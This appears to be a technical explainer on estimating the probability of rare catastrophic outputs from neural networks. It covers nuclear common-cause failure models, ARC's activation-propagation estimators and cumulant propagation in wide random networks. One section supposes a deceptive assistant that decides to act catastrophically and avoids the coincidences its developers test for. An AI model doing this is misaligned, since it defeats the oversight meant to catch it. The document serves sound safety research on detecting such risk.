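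The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) explains how the agency's analysts account for shared causes of failure when they assess how serious a fault at a nuclear plant is. It warns that these dependences are often hard to identify and that neglecting them may understate the risk. Risk studies have accounted for them since the agency's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which counted a common property, process, environment or external event as a possible cause.

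The simplest correction is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a cause that disables all the components, while the rest are independent. The NRC uses a more detailed version, the alpha-factor model, which can also represent causes that disable only some of the components. For two components A and B, its formula is

P(A and B both fail) = (α₁Q)² + α₂Q,

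where Q is each component's total failure probability, α₁ is the fraction of failure events that involve only one component, and α₂ is the fraction that involve both. With two components, this is the beta-factor model with β = α₂.

If Q is 0.01 and α₂ is 0.05, the formula gives 0.0095² + 0.0005, or about 0.0006, which is six times the independence estimate. The shared cause accounts for about 85% of this, although it causes only one in twenty failure events. The NRC also gives a formula, α₁Q + α₂, for the chance that both components fail once one has failed because of a known deficiency. With the same numbers, that chance is about 6%, compared with 1% if the failures were independent.

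Adding backups reduces the independent part of the risk but not the shared part. Suppose ten components each fail 1 time in 100, and a cause common to all ten produces 1% of each component's failures. All ten then fail together with probability about 10^(−4), rather than the 10^(−20) expected if they failed independently. The same arithmetic applies to the 20 features with a common cause, where β is about 1 in 10,000.

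The NRC found that plant operators often tried to show that a failure was independent by testing the backup equipment or looking for differences between parts. The NRC usually rejects this reasoning because one cause can act through different mechanisms. For instance, poor control of procedures might lead to a wrong switch setting on one valve and badly installed packing on another. Checking the second valve's switch would not reveal its bad packing.

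An emergency generator failed a monthly test because paint had jammed its fuel linkage. The NRC identified the cause as a failure to check that equipment still worked after maintenance. That lapse could also have affected the other generator after a different job, although the failure might have seemed independent because nobody had recently painted that generator. NRC analysts also leave a backup's failure probability unchanged after it passes a test, since it could still fail when needed.

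The NRC estimates its α values from records of past equipment failures. It acknowledges that these averages over many kinds of cause may overstate or understate the risk in a particular case. Its models also generally leave out causes that affect several different systems at once. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes from which to estimate how often a model's internal features share a cause, so they would have to find the shared causes in the model itself.

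### A decision as a common cause

ARC argues that a deceptive model sometimes acts catastrophically on purpose. This may mean that a model's deliberate decision is itself a shared cause, though that is an inference from ARC's argument rather than an experimental finding.

Suppose that building a doomsday device takes 20 steps, such as ordering a particular chemical or installing a particular valve, and that each step appears in 1 in 100 of an engineering assistant's ordinary suggestions. A benign assistant suggests these steps for unrelated projects, so the chance that a single suggestion contains all 20 could be close to 10^(−40). If an assistant is following a plan to build the device, the steps appear together because the plan requires all of them.

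If such an assistant decides to act on one input in ten billion, and then produces a complete plan half the time, the probability of catastrophe is 10^(−10) × 1/2 = 5 × 10^(−11). Coincidences on the other inputs add practically nothing. An estimator could estimate this correctly by locating the decision in the network's computation and working out how often it occurs. It could then estimate the probability of catastrophe separately for inputs with and without the decision, much as ARC's first 3-SAT correction handled each possible number of true variables.

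But the decision may not correspond to any single feature, because a network could spread the computation over many units that each have a harmless use on most inputs. The decision is also a rare event that might require the assistant to conclude that nobody is testing it, that it has the means to succeed, and that nobody would stop it. Multiplying the probabilities of these conclusions could again underestimate the risk, because one misleading document might support all three.

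The NRC's experience with different mechanisms applies here too, because an assistant with a harmful aim could pursue it in different ways on different inputs. Showing that it never suggests one dangerous design would not rule out other ways of pursuing that aim. The AI case is harder because a capable model with information about which coincidences its developers measured might avoid them during testing, whereas a maintenance fault doesn't depend on how inspectors look for it.

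Features can share causes other than a model's decision. A document about explosives may activate many related features in a benign model, and some correlations come from the inputs people write rather than from anything the model does. Decisions are still a reason to expect particularly strong dependence among the actions that matter most, because a plan combines actions that would otherwise have little to do with each other.

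### Parts that cannot coordinate

In *A Mike's-Eye View* (Alignment Research Center, June 2026), Mike Winer proposed a requirement that addresses this danger. He describes mechanistic analysis as breaking a large, frightening object into pieces that can't conspire against the person studying it. Each piece must be harmless on its own and unable to coordinate with the others to produce a bad outcome.

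Winer explains why the first condition isn't enough. Deception, like any other thinking a model does, depends on how the model's components interact. Examining a model one neuron at a time therefore wouldn't rule out deception, even though a single neuron can't be deceptively aligned. A neuron's behaviour is simple given the activations that feed into it, but it is correlated with the behaviour of other neurons and with its own behaviour on other inputs.

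To make the requirement workable, Winer suggests making the pieces simple and independent. Many of ARC's algorithms build an estimate from terms that are "subjectively" uncorrelated, meaning that a smart observer with limited computing power would not use one term to predict another. For example, such an observer might give a 52% chance that a certain party will win the next election and a 50% chance that the trillionth digit of π is even, and see no connection between the two. The digit is fixed, so the 50% reflects the observer's limited knowledge rather than randomness in π.

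Errors in a sum mostly cancel when they are uncorrelated. If an estimate is the sum of 10,000 terms, each typically wrong by one unit, uncorrelated errors leave a total error of about 100 units. If the errors all have the same sign, the total error is about 10,000 units.

Lack of correlation is a weaker condition than the independence Winer asks for, though, and the difference matters for rare events. Each of the 31 bits built from five coin tosses is as likely to be 0 as 1, and every pair is independent, yet all 31 equal 1 far more often than they would if they were fully independent. They would still pass a test for simple, pairwise uncorrelated pieces. An estimator would have to rule out dependence among larger groups too, or find the five tosses and treat those as the pieces.

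Assumptions of subjective independence can also be wrong. Winer concedes that his estimator for numbers with an even or odd count of prime factors could perform terribly, because it relies on the unproven assumption that different numbers' scores are unrelated. ARC relies on the no-coincidence principle here, but even if some argument would reveal a connection, the estimator can't account for the connection until someone supplies that argument.

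## Passing a distribution of activations through the layers

An estimator must record the dependences inside a network to account for them. In its post on tail risk, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a scheme that records them one layer at a time. The scheme starts from the input distribution, derives an approximate distribution for the first layer's activations, uses that to derive one for the second layer, and continues to the output. ARC believes the scheme is fundamentally flawed, but chose it because it is easy to explain and still involves the main difficulties of the problem.

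### The general procedure

Suppose the catastrophe detector C is a neural network. Attaching it to the end of the model M gives one deeper network, which takes an input x_0 and outputs C(M(x_0)). This network is a chain of n steps, f_0 to f_(n−1). A typical step multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights and then applies the ReLU function. Each step computes x_(i+1) = f_i(x_i), and x_n is the output, either 0 or 1.

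Researchers choose a family of distributions for each layer, such as all Gaussians, and a rule for getting from one layer to the next. They then proceed as follows:

1. Start with P_0, the input distribution D, which must belong to the first family.
2. At each step, suppose that x_i follows P_i, and choose the member of the next family that best approximates the distribution of f_i(x_i). Call it P_(i+1).
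3. At the end, read off the probability that P_n gives to the output 1.

*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) separates each step into a deduction and a projection. The deduction computes the exact distribution that f_i produces from P_i, and the projection replaces it with the nearest member of the chosen family. The projections introduce all the error, but without them the distributions would soon become too complicated to write down. A layer of 1,000 ReLU units can split a Gaussian into up to 2^1000 pieces, one for each pattern of active and inactive units.

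Finite lists of inputs are one family of distributions that needs no projection. If D is such a list, applying each step to every item gives the exact rate of catastrophe. This is the same as running the network on those inputs, and the rate is zero unless the list already contains a catastrophic one. The framework is meant for broader distributions, such as all the inputs a red team's search might produce.

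### Method 1: covariance propagation

ARC's first method, covariance propagation, models the activations at every layer as Gaussian. Means and covariances fully describe a Gaussian, so the estimator only has to track these. Christiano, Neyman and Xu had already described this method for circuits that add and multiply numbers. Tracking only the means would take less computation but be much cruder. For a standard Gaussian z, it would estimate the average of z² as 0 × 0 = 0, when the true average is 1.

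Christiano, Neyman and Xu give two reasons for assuming a Gaussian. Among distributions with given means and covariances, the Gaussian has the most entropy, so it adds the least further information. And if the true distribution isn't Gaussian, it is often unclear in which direction it differs.

The estimator chooses the next Gaussian by moment matching, which means giving it the same means and covariances as the distribution it replaces. This minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. The KL divergence here is the average, over the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the Gaussian's probability.

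Multiplying by weights is easy to handle. If the activations have mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, then multiplying by a weight matrix W and adding a bias vector b gives them mean Wμ + b and covariance WΣWᵀ. A Gaussian remains Gaussian, so this step introduces no error.

The ReLU function does cause errors. For a single unit whose input is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let α = μ/σ. Write φ for the standard bell curve and Φ(α) for the area under it to the left of α. The output then has

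mean = μΦ(α) + σφ(α)

mean square = (μ² + σ²)Φ(α) + μσφ(α).

For a standard Gaussian input, μ = 0 and σ = 1, so the output has mean φ(0) = 0.399 and mean square 0.5. Its variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341, and its standard deviation is 0.584. These values are exact, and the matched Gaussian has the same mean and variance.

Suppose a catastrophe occurs if the output exceeds 3. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the true probability is the chance that a standard Gaussian exceeds 3, which is 0.00135. For the matched Gaussian, 3 is (3 − 0.399)/0.584 = 4.46 standard deviations above the mean, so its probability of exceeding 3 is about 4 × 10^(−6). The estimate is about 300 times too low, and this factor grows quickly with the threshold.

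| Threshold | True probability of exceeding it | Matched Gaussian | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.152 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 4 × 10^(−6) | 300 |
| 5 | 3 × 10^(−7) | 1.6 × 10^(−15) | 180 million |

The true output is zero half the time and otherwise follows the right half of the original bell curve. The matched Gaussian is a narrower, symmetrical bell that fits well near the middle but badly in the tail. About a quarter of its probability is below zero, although a ReLU output is never negative.

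Later layers can reduce this error, because a sum of many independent quantities is closer to Gaussian than each one is. If the next layer adds 100 independent outputs of this kind, the chance that the total is at least 4.46 standard deviations above its mean is about 2.5 × 10^(−5). The Gaussian estimate is still 4 × 10^(−6), which is now only about six times too low.

Wu's example, meant to favour covariance propagation, is a network that computes ReLU(x − 10) for a standard Gaussian x. Its output is almost always zero, so a sampler couldn't distinguish it from a network that always outputs zero. Covariance propagation can, because it gives the correct mean of about 7 × 10^(−25). Wu argues that it would also beat sampling at estimating the chance that the output exceeds 1, if errors are measured on a logarithmic scale. This is true only because sampling gives zero, which is infinitely wrong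 on that scale. A correct mean doesn't guarantee a usable estimate of the tail, since the true chance here is about 2 × 10^(−28), while a Gaussian with the output's mean and variance gives a number with more than 10^24 zeros after the decimal point.

The remaining task is to update the covariance between two different units. The exact value depends on a two-dimensional Gaussian integral with no closed form. Wu considers either computing the integral numerically for each pair or applying ReLU to one unit at a time, which avoids the integral but requires a new projection after every unit. He prefers the numerical option, which he expects to be more accurate.

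Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026; a different Wu) use an approximation that takes less compute in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. For ReLU, they multiply the covariance of two units' inputs by each unit's probability of being active. For two standard Gaussian inputs with a correlation of 0.1, this gives an output covariance of 0.1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.025, close to the exact 0.0258. According to their error analysis, using exact values would make little difference in wide networks with random weights, where correlations between units are small. They trace this line of work back at least to 1999, when Frey and Hinton published formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU output.

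### Method 2: independent features

A Gaussian is a poor model of a feature that is usually absent but occasionally strong. Suppose a feature has strength 10 on 1 input in 1,000 and 0 on the rest. Its strength exceeds 5 with probability 0.001, but under a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, this probability would be about 2 × 10^(−56).

ARC's second method models a layer with a list of feature vectors v_1, …, v_m and a distribution Q_j, which can have any shape, for the strength of each one. To generate a set of activations, one draws a strength a_j from each Q_j independently and adds up the vectors a_j v_j. This applies the presumption of independence to features instead of individual units, in the hope that the right features are close to independent.

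The idea resembles a sparse autoencoder, which researchers use to find meaningful features inside a network. An encoder turns a layer's activations into a longer list of feature strengths, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the activations from it. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active on each input. But the autoencoder learns from activations recorded on sampled inputs, which probably include no catastrophic ones, so it may never learn the features that matter for catastrophe.

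In *Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders*, Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson describe an estimator that avoids sampling altogether. It uses a variational autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder output probability distributions instead of single values. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is a special case in which the encoder is deterministic, the decoder adds Gaussian noise, and each feature's strength follows an exponential distribution. Sparse autoencoders are usually trained separately on each layer's recorded activations. The estimator instead learns each layer's features from its model of the previous layer, so it never has to run an input through the network.

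The calculation depends on two restrictions. Each layer's activations must be a sum of independent features plus Gaussian noise, and each step of the network may apply a nonlinear function in only one direction. The loss can then be computed as follows:

1. Pick a few directions in the space of activations. The amount of activation in each direction is a weighted sum of the independent feature strengths, plus noise.
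2. Compute the joint distribution of these amounts on a grid of possible values. For independent quantities, the distribution of the sum is a convolution of the separate distributions, which a standard algorithm (the fast Fourier transform) computes quickly.
3. Apply the step's nonlinear function to every point on the grid.
4. Average each part of the loss over the grid. This is enough because every part depends on only a few directions at a time.

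The number of directions must stay small because a grid with 1,000 possible values for each direction has a million points for two directions and a billion for three.

The resulting loss is an upper bound on the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log probability of the activations under the new model. For a fixed distribution of activations, cross-entropy differs from KL divergence only by a constant, so lowering either one improves the model's average fit.

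But average fit is the wrong target for rare events. ARC gives the example of a "lethality" feature, which might be very informative about whether a model will act catastrophically but almost useless for describing its activations on typical inputs. The loss covers every possible input, so this feature does affect it, but the effect can be tiny. Suppose an event has probability 10^(−9) and the activation model gives it 10^(−12). This thousandfold underestimate adds only about 6 × 10^(−9) to the KL divergence. Improving an ordinary feature enough to lower the loss by 0.001 would help more than 100,000 times as much as correcting the underestimate. If the activation model can include only a limited number of features, training will favour the ordinary one.

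The obvious remedy is a loss that gives more weight to differences that affect the probability of catastrophe, but ARC has not defined one. Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson call this one of the most important open questions in their work.

They also note that the method assumes a network represents concepts as independent directions in its activations. Researchers often assume that concepts are directions, but independence is a much stronger assumption. Because each step allows only one nonlinear direction, a layer of 1,000 units takes about 1,000 steps, and they expect the accumulated error to be unacceptable in practice. Even when a step changes nothing, the method can fail to recover the original distribution exactly, as it does with just two on-off features pointing in nearly the same direction. A good fit at every step also doesn't ensure a good fit at the end, since there is no useful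 general bound on how the errors combine.

### Computing the same thing twice

ARC's first objection to the framework is that modelling one layer at a time discards information about how each value was computed, and better families of distributions would not fix this. Thomas Read, a researcher at ARC, gave an example with two steps. Let h be a complicated function that outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the other half, with no visible pattern. The first step computes y = h(x) and passes on both x and y. The second step computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if it equals y.

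The network always outputs 1, because h(x) equals itself. But a simple family of distributions can't represent the relationship between x and h(x), so after the first step the estimator treats y as a coin flip unrelated to x. At the second step it treats the newly computed h(x) as another coin flip. Two independent coin flips agree half the time, so the estimate is 0.5.

The error is much larger with more bits. If a network computes 40 such bits twice and acts catastrophically when all of them match, it always acts catastrophically, but the estimated probability is 2^(−40), or about one in a trillion. If it acts catastrophically only when at least one bit fails to match, it never does so, but the estimate is nearly 1.

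The framework assumes that the approximation errors at different layers are unrelated. Here both steps make the same error, because each replaces the same unknown value with a new coin flip. ARC hopes that an estimator could detect that the two steps perform similar computations and use a single coin flip for both. It would then correctly estimate that the network always outputs 1. This would require modeling the activations of all layers together.

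### Impossible activations

ARC's second objection applies to a joint model of all the layers and uses an example from Eric Neyman. The activations a network produces are consistent with one another because they all come from the same input. A probability distribution over activations must either give some probability to inconsistent combinations or exclude them all, and ARC argues that both choices cause problems.

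A network can contain consistency checks, which recompute a value and compare it with the earlier result, as Read's example does. These checks always pass on real inputs, but if the approximate distribution allows some inconsistent combinations of activations, the estimator will assign some probability to failure. If the network does something unusual after a failed check, the estimate will include behaviour that can never occur. The matched Gaussian for a ReLU output has the same problem on a small scale. A later unit that responds only to negative values of that output would never be active, but the estimator would give it about a one in four chance of being active.

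If the distribution excludes every inconsistent combination of activations, then each set of activations it allows comes from some real input. The whole distribution therefore corresponds to a distribution over inputs, and the estimate is the exact rate of catastrophe for those inputs. But this also prevents the estimator from making reasonable guesses.

Neyman's example is a function f with N possible inputs. With probability 1/2, f gives 0 on every input. Otherwise it gives 1 on exactly one input and 0 on the rest. Suppose that no efficient algorithm can tell which kind of function f is. (ARC thinks that a suitable choice of random 3-SAT formulas would have this property.) For a random input, the chance that f gives 1 is either 0 or 1/N, and each is equally likely, so a reasonable estimate is

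1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/N = 1/(2N).

With a trillion inputs, this is 5 × 10^(−13).

An estimator that must be exact for some input distribution can't reliably give this answer. If f is 0 everywhere, the rate is zero for every input distribution, so a nonzero estimate would prove that f outputs 1 somewhere, which by assumption is too hard to determine. The estimator must therefore answer 0 in general, even though half of these functions output 1 on some input. Like a red team, it could report a risk only after establishing that a catastrophic input exists.

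Both objections rely on constructed functions and don't show how large the errors would be in an ordinary trained network. When ARC published the post, its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments. Importance sampling draws samples from a distribution where the rare event is common, then reweights the results.

### Moments without a distribution

ARC's suggested solution is to stop requiring a probability distribution over activations. The estimator would instead track moments, which are averages of activations and of their products, and calculate its estimate directly from them. The moments could contradict one another, so that no distribution could have all of them, as long as the estimator had not detected any particular contradiction.

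In Neyman's example, such an estimator could estimate the average value of f as 1/(2N), although the true average for a random input is either 0 or 1/N. In Read's example, once someone points out that the network computes the same value twice, the estimator would have to treat the two results as equal. It could therefore take into account the facts it has been shown while remaining uncertain about facts that are hard to establish.

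Tracking moments separately makes some contradictions easy to produce. Christiano, Neyman and Xu consider three quantities X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X with Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y with Z. To save computation, the estimator hasn't tracked the covariance of X with Z and assumes it is zero. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² then comes out as

6 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2,

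although a square can never be negative.

Replacing the answer with zero has a drawback, as it did for the negative 3-SAT estimates. Here, it discards the information behind the answer. A better correction fills in the missing covariance with the maximum-entropy choice, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the average to 0.42. Tracking every covariance would also prevent the problem here, but similar contradictions can arise among averages of products of three or more quantities.

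ARC's post gives the sum-of-squares algorithm as an example of how a better estimator might work. The algorithm tracks moments up to a chosen order and requires the average of every square it can form from them to be at least zero. This rules out answers like −1.2, but the moments still need not belong to any real distribution. Extending covariance propagation to track higher-order cumulants also leaves the layer-by-layer framework because, as Wu notes, it no longer amounts to projecting onto a simpler family of distributions.

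## Cumulant propagation in wide random networks

Covariance propagation misjudges tails because it treats every layer as Gaussian. In 2022 Christiano, Neyman and Xu described a way to correct this, for circuits that add and multiply numbers, by also tracking higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. In May 2026 Wu and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks with random weights. In wide networks with few layers, it is far more accurate than random sampling for the same computation.

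### The estimation problem

The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each unit takes a weighted sum of all the units in the previous layer and then applies an activation function φ, such as ReLU. Every layer has n units, and n is called the width. A network with L hidden layers has L + 1 weight matrices and no bias terms:

M(x) = W_(L+1) φ(W_L … φ(W_2 φ(W_1 x)) …)

Each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard way to set weights before training. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians. Given the weights, the estimator must return each output's average over all inputs without running the network on any of them.

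The estimate has to be accurate for one particular network. Theorists of wide networks more often fix an input and average the output over the random weights. Here that average is zero, because each final weight is as likely to be positive as negative, so it gives no information about that particular network. Wu and colleagues average over weights only when they score their estimates.

The baseline is random sampling, which needs about 1/ε² inputs to reach a typical error of ε. Each run through the network takes about n² operations per layer, so for a fixed number of layers the total compute is proportional to n²/ε². Beating this baseline here is a small test of the matching sampling principle, the Alignment Research Center's conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as random sampling with the same compute.

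### Cumulants beyond the covariance

The first-order cumulants of a set of quantities are their means, and the second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) is the average product of the three quantities' deviations from their means. From the fourth order on, the definition also subtracts products of lower-order cumulants. For a Gaussian, every cumulant above the second order is zero.

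Third-order cumulants can detect dependence that does not appear in covariances. If two bits are independent fair coin tosses and a third bit is 1 exactly when they agree, the covariance of each pair is zero, but the third-order cumulant of the three bits is 1/8. If the third bit is instead 1 exactly when the tosses differ, the cumulant is −1/8. In both cases, adding the cumulant to the product of the means gives the correct probability that all three bits equal 1.

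Higher-order cumulants matter less in a wide random network because each unit sums many activations with unrelated weights, which makes the total close to Gaussian. For example, a standard Gaussian passed through ReLU has a skewness (the third-order cumulant after rescaling to variance 1) of 1.64, but the sum of 100 independent such outputs has a skewness of only 0.164. An estimator can therefore start from the Gaussian and add corrections, largest first.

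### Hermite expansions

Activation functions are the difficult step, because they mix cumulants of different orders. Wu and colleagues first rewrite each activation function as a sum of Hermite polynomials. The first four are 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. They suit Gaussian inputs because the product of any two different ones averages zero over a standard Gaussian. The expansion is

φ(z) = c_0 + c_1 z + (c_2/2)(z² − 1) + (c_3/6)(z³ − 3z) + …

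where each coefficient c_k is the average of φ(z) times the kth polynomial. For ReLU and a standard Gaussian, c_0 is 0.399, c_1 is 0.5, c_2 is 0.399 and c_3 is zero. The coefficient c_0 is the average output and c_1 is the average slope. If a unit's input has a different mean or variance, the algorithm recomputes the coefficients for that unit.

For two standard Gaussian inputs with correlation r, the covariance of the outputs is then

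c_1² r + (c_2²/2) r² + (c_3²/6) r³ + …

The team's shortcut for covariance propagation keeps only the first term. At r = 0.1, the second term accounts for the 0.0008 that the shortcut leaves out. In a random network of width 256, the correlation between two units is typically about 1/√256, or 0.06, so the later terms shrink even faster than at r = 0.1.

Similar series exist for higher-order cumulants, and the researchers organise their terms with diagrams. Each unit is a group of dots, and the number of dots determines which Hermite coefficient the unit contributes. Each link between dots represents a cumulant of the inputs. The formula includes only connected diagrams. It excludes any link that covers only one dot, or only two dots of the same unit, because the Hermite coefficients already include each unit's mean and variance.

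For three units with standard Gaussian inputs a, b and c, or inputs close to that, the leading terms of the output's third-order cumulant are

c_1³ κ(a, b, c) + c_1² c_2 [Cov(a, b)Cov(a, c) + Cov(a, b)Cov(b, c) + Cov(a, c)Cov(b, c)].

The terms in brackets show how departures from a Gaussian arise. If the inputs are exactly Gaussian, κ(a, b, c) is zero, but when their pairwise correlations are 0.1, ReLU still produces outputs with a third-order cumulant of about 0.003. Covariance propagation discards third-order cumulants at every layer.

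### The algorithm

The user chooses a maximum order K. The basic algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input. Every variance is 1 and everything else is zero.
2. At each weight matrix, multiply every index of every cumulant by the weights. Means need one copy of W and covariances two, as in covariance propagation, and third-order cumulants need three. Programmers call this kind of sum over shared indices an einsum.
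3. At each activation function, compute the Hermite coefficients from each unit's estimated mean and variance. Add up the largest diagrams and drop the rest.
4. At the output, return the means.

This version needs two adjustments to work. One is for cumulants that count the same unit more than once, such as a variance, which is the covariance of a unit with itself. A variance has r = 1 in the covariance series, so the later terms do not shrink quickly. For ReLU, the first term gives 0.25 but the true variance is 0.341, and making the network wider does not reduce this error.

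Wu and colleagues avoid it with power cumulants, which are cumulants of powers of the activations. To find a variance, they treat φ² as another activation function, compute its average exactly, and subtract the square of the average of φ. For a third-order cumulant that counts unit a twice and unit b once, they use

Cov(φ(a)², φ(b)) − 2 × mean of φ(a) × Cov(φ(a), φ(b)).

Every cumulant on the right involves distinct units, so cutting off its series is safe.

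The other adjustment applies when K is odd. In a wide random network, the square of an rth-order cumulant is typically about n^(1−r), but it is about n^(2−r) if every unit in it appears an even number of times. The algorithm's target mean squared error is about n^(−K). When K is odd, order K + 1 contains cumulants in which all the units pair up, and their squares are about n^(1−K), so they are too large to ignore. The algorithm keeps only their sum, a single number called the full trace, which for K = 1 is the sum of the variances. One number is enough because the distribution of the random weights is the same in every direction.

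When the researchers removed both adjustments to test whether they were necessary, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider, as their analysis had predicted, and the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling. In effect, the test removed only the trace at K = 1 and only the power cumulants at even K, so it also covered each adjustment separately. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a post accompanying the paper, says that the team found these details only after setting out to outperform sampling.

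### A network with two units per layer

A constructed example with two units per layer shows how K = 1 and K = 2 work. The inputs x1 and x2 are independent standard Gaussians. The first hidden layer computes

a1 = ReLU(x1) and a2 = ReLU(0.6x1 + 0.8x2).

The second hidden layer computes ReLU(a1 + a2) and ReLU(a1 − a2), which the final weights pass on unchanged.

With K = 1, the algorithm tracks the means and the average variance. The first layer receives two standard Gaussians, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so a1 and a2 each have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. Their sum has mean 0.798 and their difference has mean 0. Because the algorithm ignores the covariance, it assigns both a variance of 2 × 0.341 = 0.682. It then treats both as Gaussian and estimates their mean ReLU outputs as 0.871 and 0.329.

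With K = 2, the algorithm also estimates the covariance of a1 and a2. Their inputs have a correlation of 0.6, so the leading term of the covariance is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. Including this term raises the variance of the sum to 0.982 and lowers that of the difference to 0.382. The resulting estimates are 0.916 for the sum and 0.246 for the difference.

| Output | True mean | K = 1 | K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
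| ReLU(a1 + a2) | 0.798 | 0.871 | 0.916 |
| ReLU(a1 − a2) | 0.178 | 0.329 | 0.246 |

Tracking the covariance improves the estimate of the sum's variance but worsens the estimate of the mean after the second ReLU. The sum a1 + a2 is never negative, so the second ReLU leaves it unchanged and the true mean stays at 0.798. A Gaussian with the same mean has some probability below zero, and ReLU raises its mean by setting those negative values to zero. K = 2 gets much closer to the sum's true variance of 1.04, but this larger variance puts more probability below zero. Most of the remaining error comes from the shape of the distribution, which neither version tracks.

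The experiments showed the same weakness in narrow networks, where raising K sometimes increased the error. Neither version has this problem with a single hidden layer, because the first layer's inputs are truly Gaussian, which makes the estimates exact.

### Storing third-order cumulants in factors

The highest-order cumulants take most of the computation. A layer of 256 units has about 17 million third-order cumulants, counting every ordering, and multiplying them by the weights takes about n⁴ operations, where n is the number of units per layer. In general, the basic algorithm takes about n^(K+1) operations per layer to track cumulants up to order K.

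From K = 3 upwards, a factorized version produces the same estimates with about n^K operations. It never writes out the full table of highest-order cumulants. For K = 3, it stores three smaller matrices A, B and C and represents the third-order cumulant of units i, j and k as

the sum over m of A_im B_jm C_km,

averaged over the six ways of assigning i, j and k to the three matrices. At a linear layer, the algorithm only has to compute WA, WB and WC.

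This works because the activation step creates new third-order cumulants mostly from products of covariances, such as Cov(a, b)Cov(b, c), and products already have the required form. But each layer adds 6n columns to the matrices, and every later layer must process those columns too. The total number of operations therefore grows with the square of the depth, while the basic algorithm's grows in proportion to depth. Based on the leading terms of the paper's operation counts, the factorized version needs about a fifth as many operations as the basic one for K = 3, width 256 and four hidden layers. It can need more operations than the basic version in narrow, deep networks.

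The researchers also tried an augmented version that tracks some cumulants of the next order up. It is more accurate for a given K but takes more computation.

### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about the average squared error over random networks as the width n grows. Both assume a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial activation functions, and independent Gaussian weights with variance 2/n. The tolerance ε may shrink as the networks widen, but it must stay above 1/n^k for some fixed k.

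Under these conditions, the basic algorithm achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time O(n²/ε²), which matches sampling up to a constant factor. If ε² is also at most of order 1/n², the factorized algorithm takes O(n/ε²), which is faster by a factor of n. Because of the extra condition, this speedup applies only when there is enough compute to sample at least about n inputs.

The costs of reaching an error of exactly n^(−K) show where the saving comes from:

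| Method | Operations, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | n^(K+2) |
| Basic algorithm | n^(K+1) |
| Factorized algorithm, K at least 3 | n^K |

The theorems guarantee a smaller saving than this because K must be a whole number. A tolerance slightly stricter than n^(−3) already requires K = 4. The basic algorithm then takes about n⁵ operations, as many as sampling, while the factorized one takes n⁴.

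The proofs do not cover ReLU, which the main experiments use. For a polynomial activation function, the sum over diagrams has finitely many terms. For other activation functions it is infinite, and the researchers do not expect it to converge at any fixed width. They expect a fixed truncation of the sum to become accurate as the width grows, but they have not proved this. ReLU has the further difficulty that some of its Hermite coefficients become unbounded as a unit's variance approaches zero.

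Unlike sampling's error, this error may also grow with depth, which results at a fixed depth don't show. The researchers conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the depth and n is the width. If so, doubling the depth could multiply the error by 16 at K = 4, and one would have to double the width to compensate.

### Tests against sampling

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, with K from 1 to 4. For each setting, the researchers averaged the squared error over all outputs and five random seeds. They estimated the true means from 2^34 (about 17 billion) samples, far more than any of the algorithms' compute budgets allowed. They divided the squared errors by the variance of a single run, so that sampling with N inputs has a score of exactly 1/N.

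These are the results at width 256 for the factorized versions, with the same number of arithmetic operations for both methods:

| Hidden layers | Comparison with random sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once K reaches 4 |

With four hidden layers, the best algorithms beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling spreads its inputs more evenly than ordinary random sampling, but improved on it by a factor of only 1 to 10.

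The conjectured error bound helps explain why the factorized algorithm loses its advantage over sampling at eight layers. Going from two hidden layers to eight multiplies (L/n)^4 by 256. It also multiplies the algorithm's operation count at K = 4 by about 12, but sampling's by only 3. Together these changes shrink the advantage by a factor of about 1,000, which is roughly its size at two layers. Wider networks should restore the advantage, but nobody knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when depth grows without limit.

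Other tests supported the theory, with error falling roughly in proportion to n^(−K) as width increased and rising roughly in proportion to L^K as depth increased. Networks using tanh or GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, gave similar results. The team computed the Hermite coefficients for these two functions by evaluating each function at 100 chosen points, and concedes that this step arguably involves sampling.

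The algorithms compare better with sampling on operation counts than on running time. Reordering a cumulant's indices doesn't change its value, so an efficient program would compute each distinct value only once. The team's program repeated much of this work, and the team left the repetition out of the operation counts. The program also spent most of its time on a small share of the operations, which the team had written inefficiently in Python. When the team measured running time on B200 graphics processors, the algorithms still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but they generally did less well than on operation counts, and ARC says they often lose to sampling. The team expects better programming to close most of the gap but has not yet shown this.

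### Estimating rare outputs

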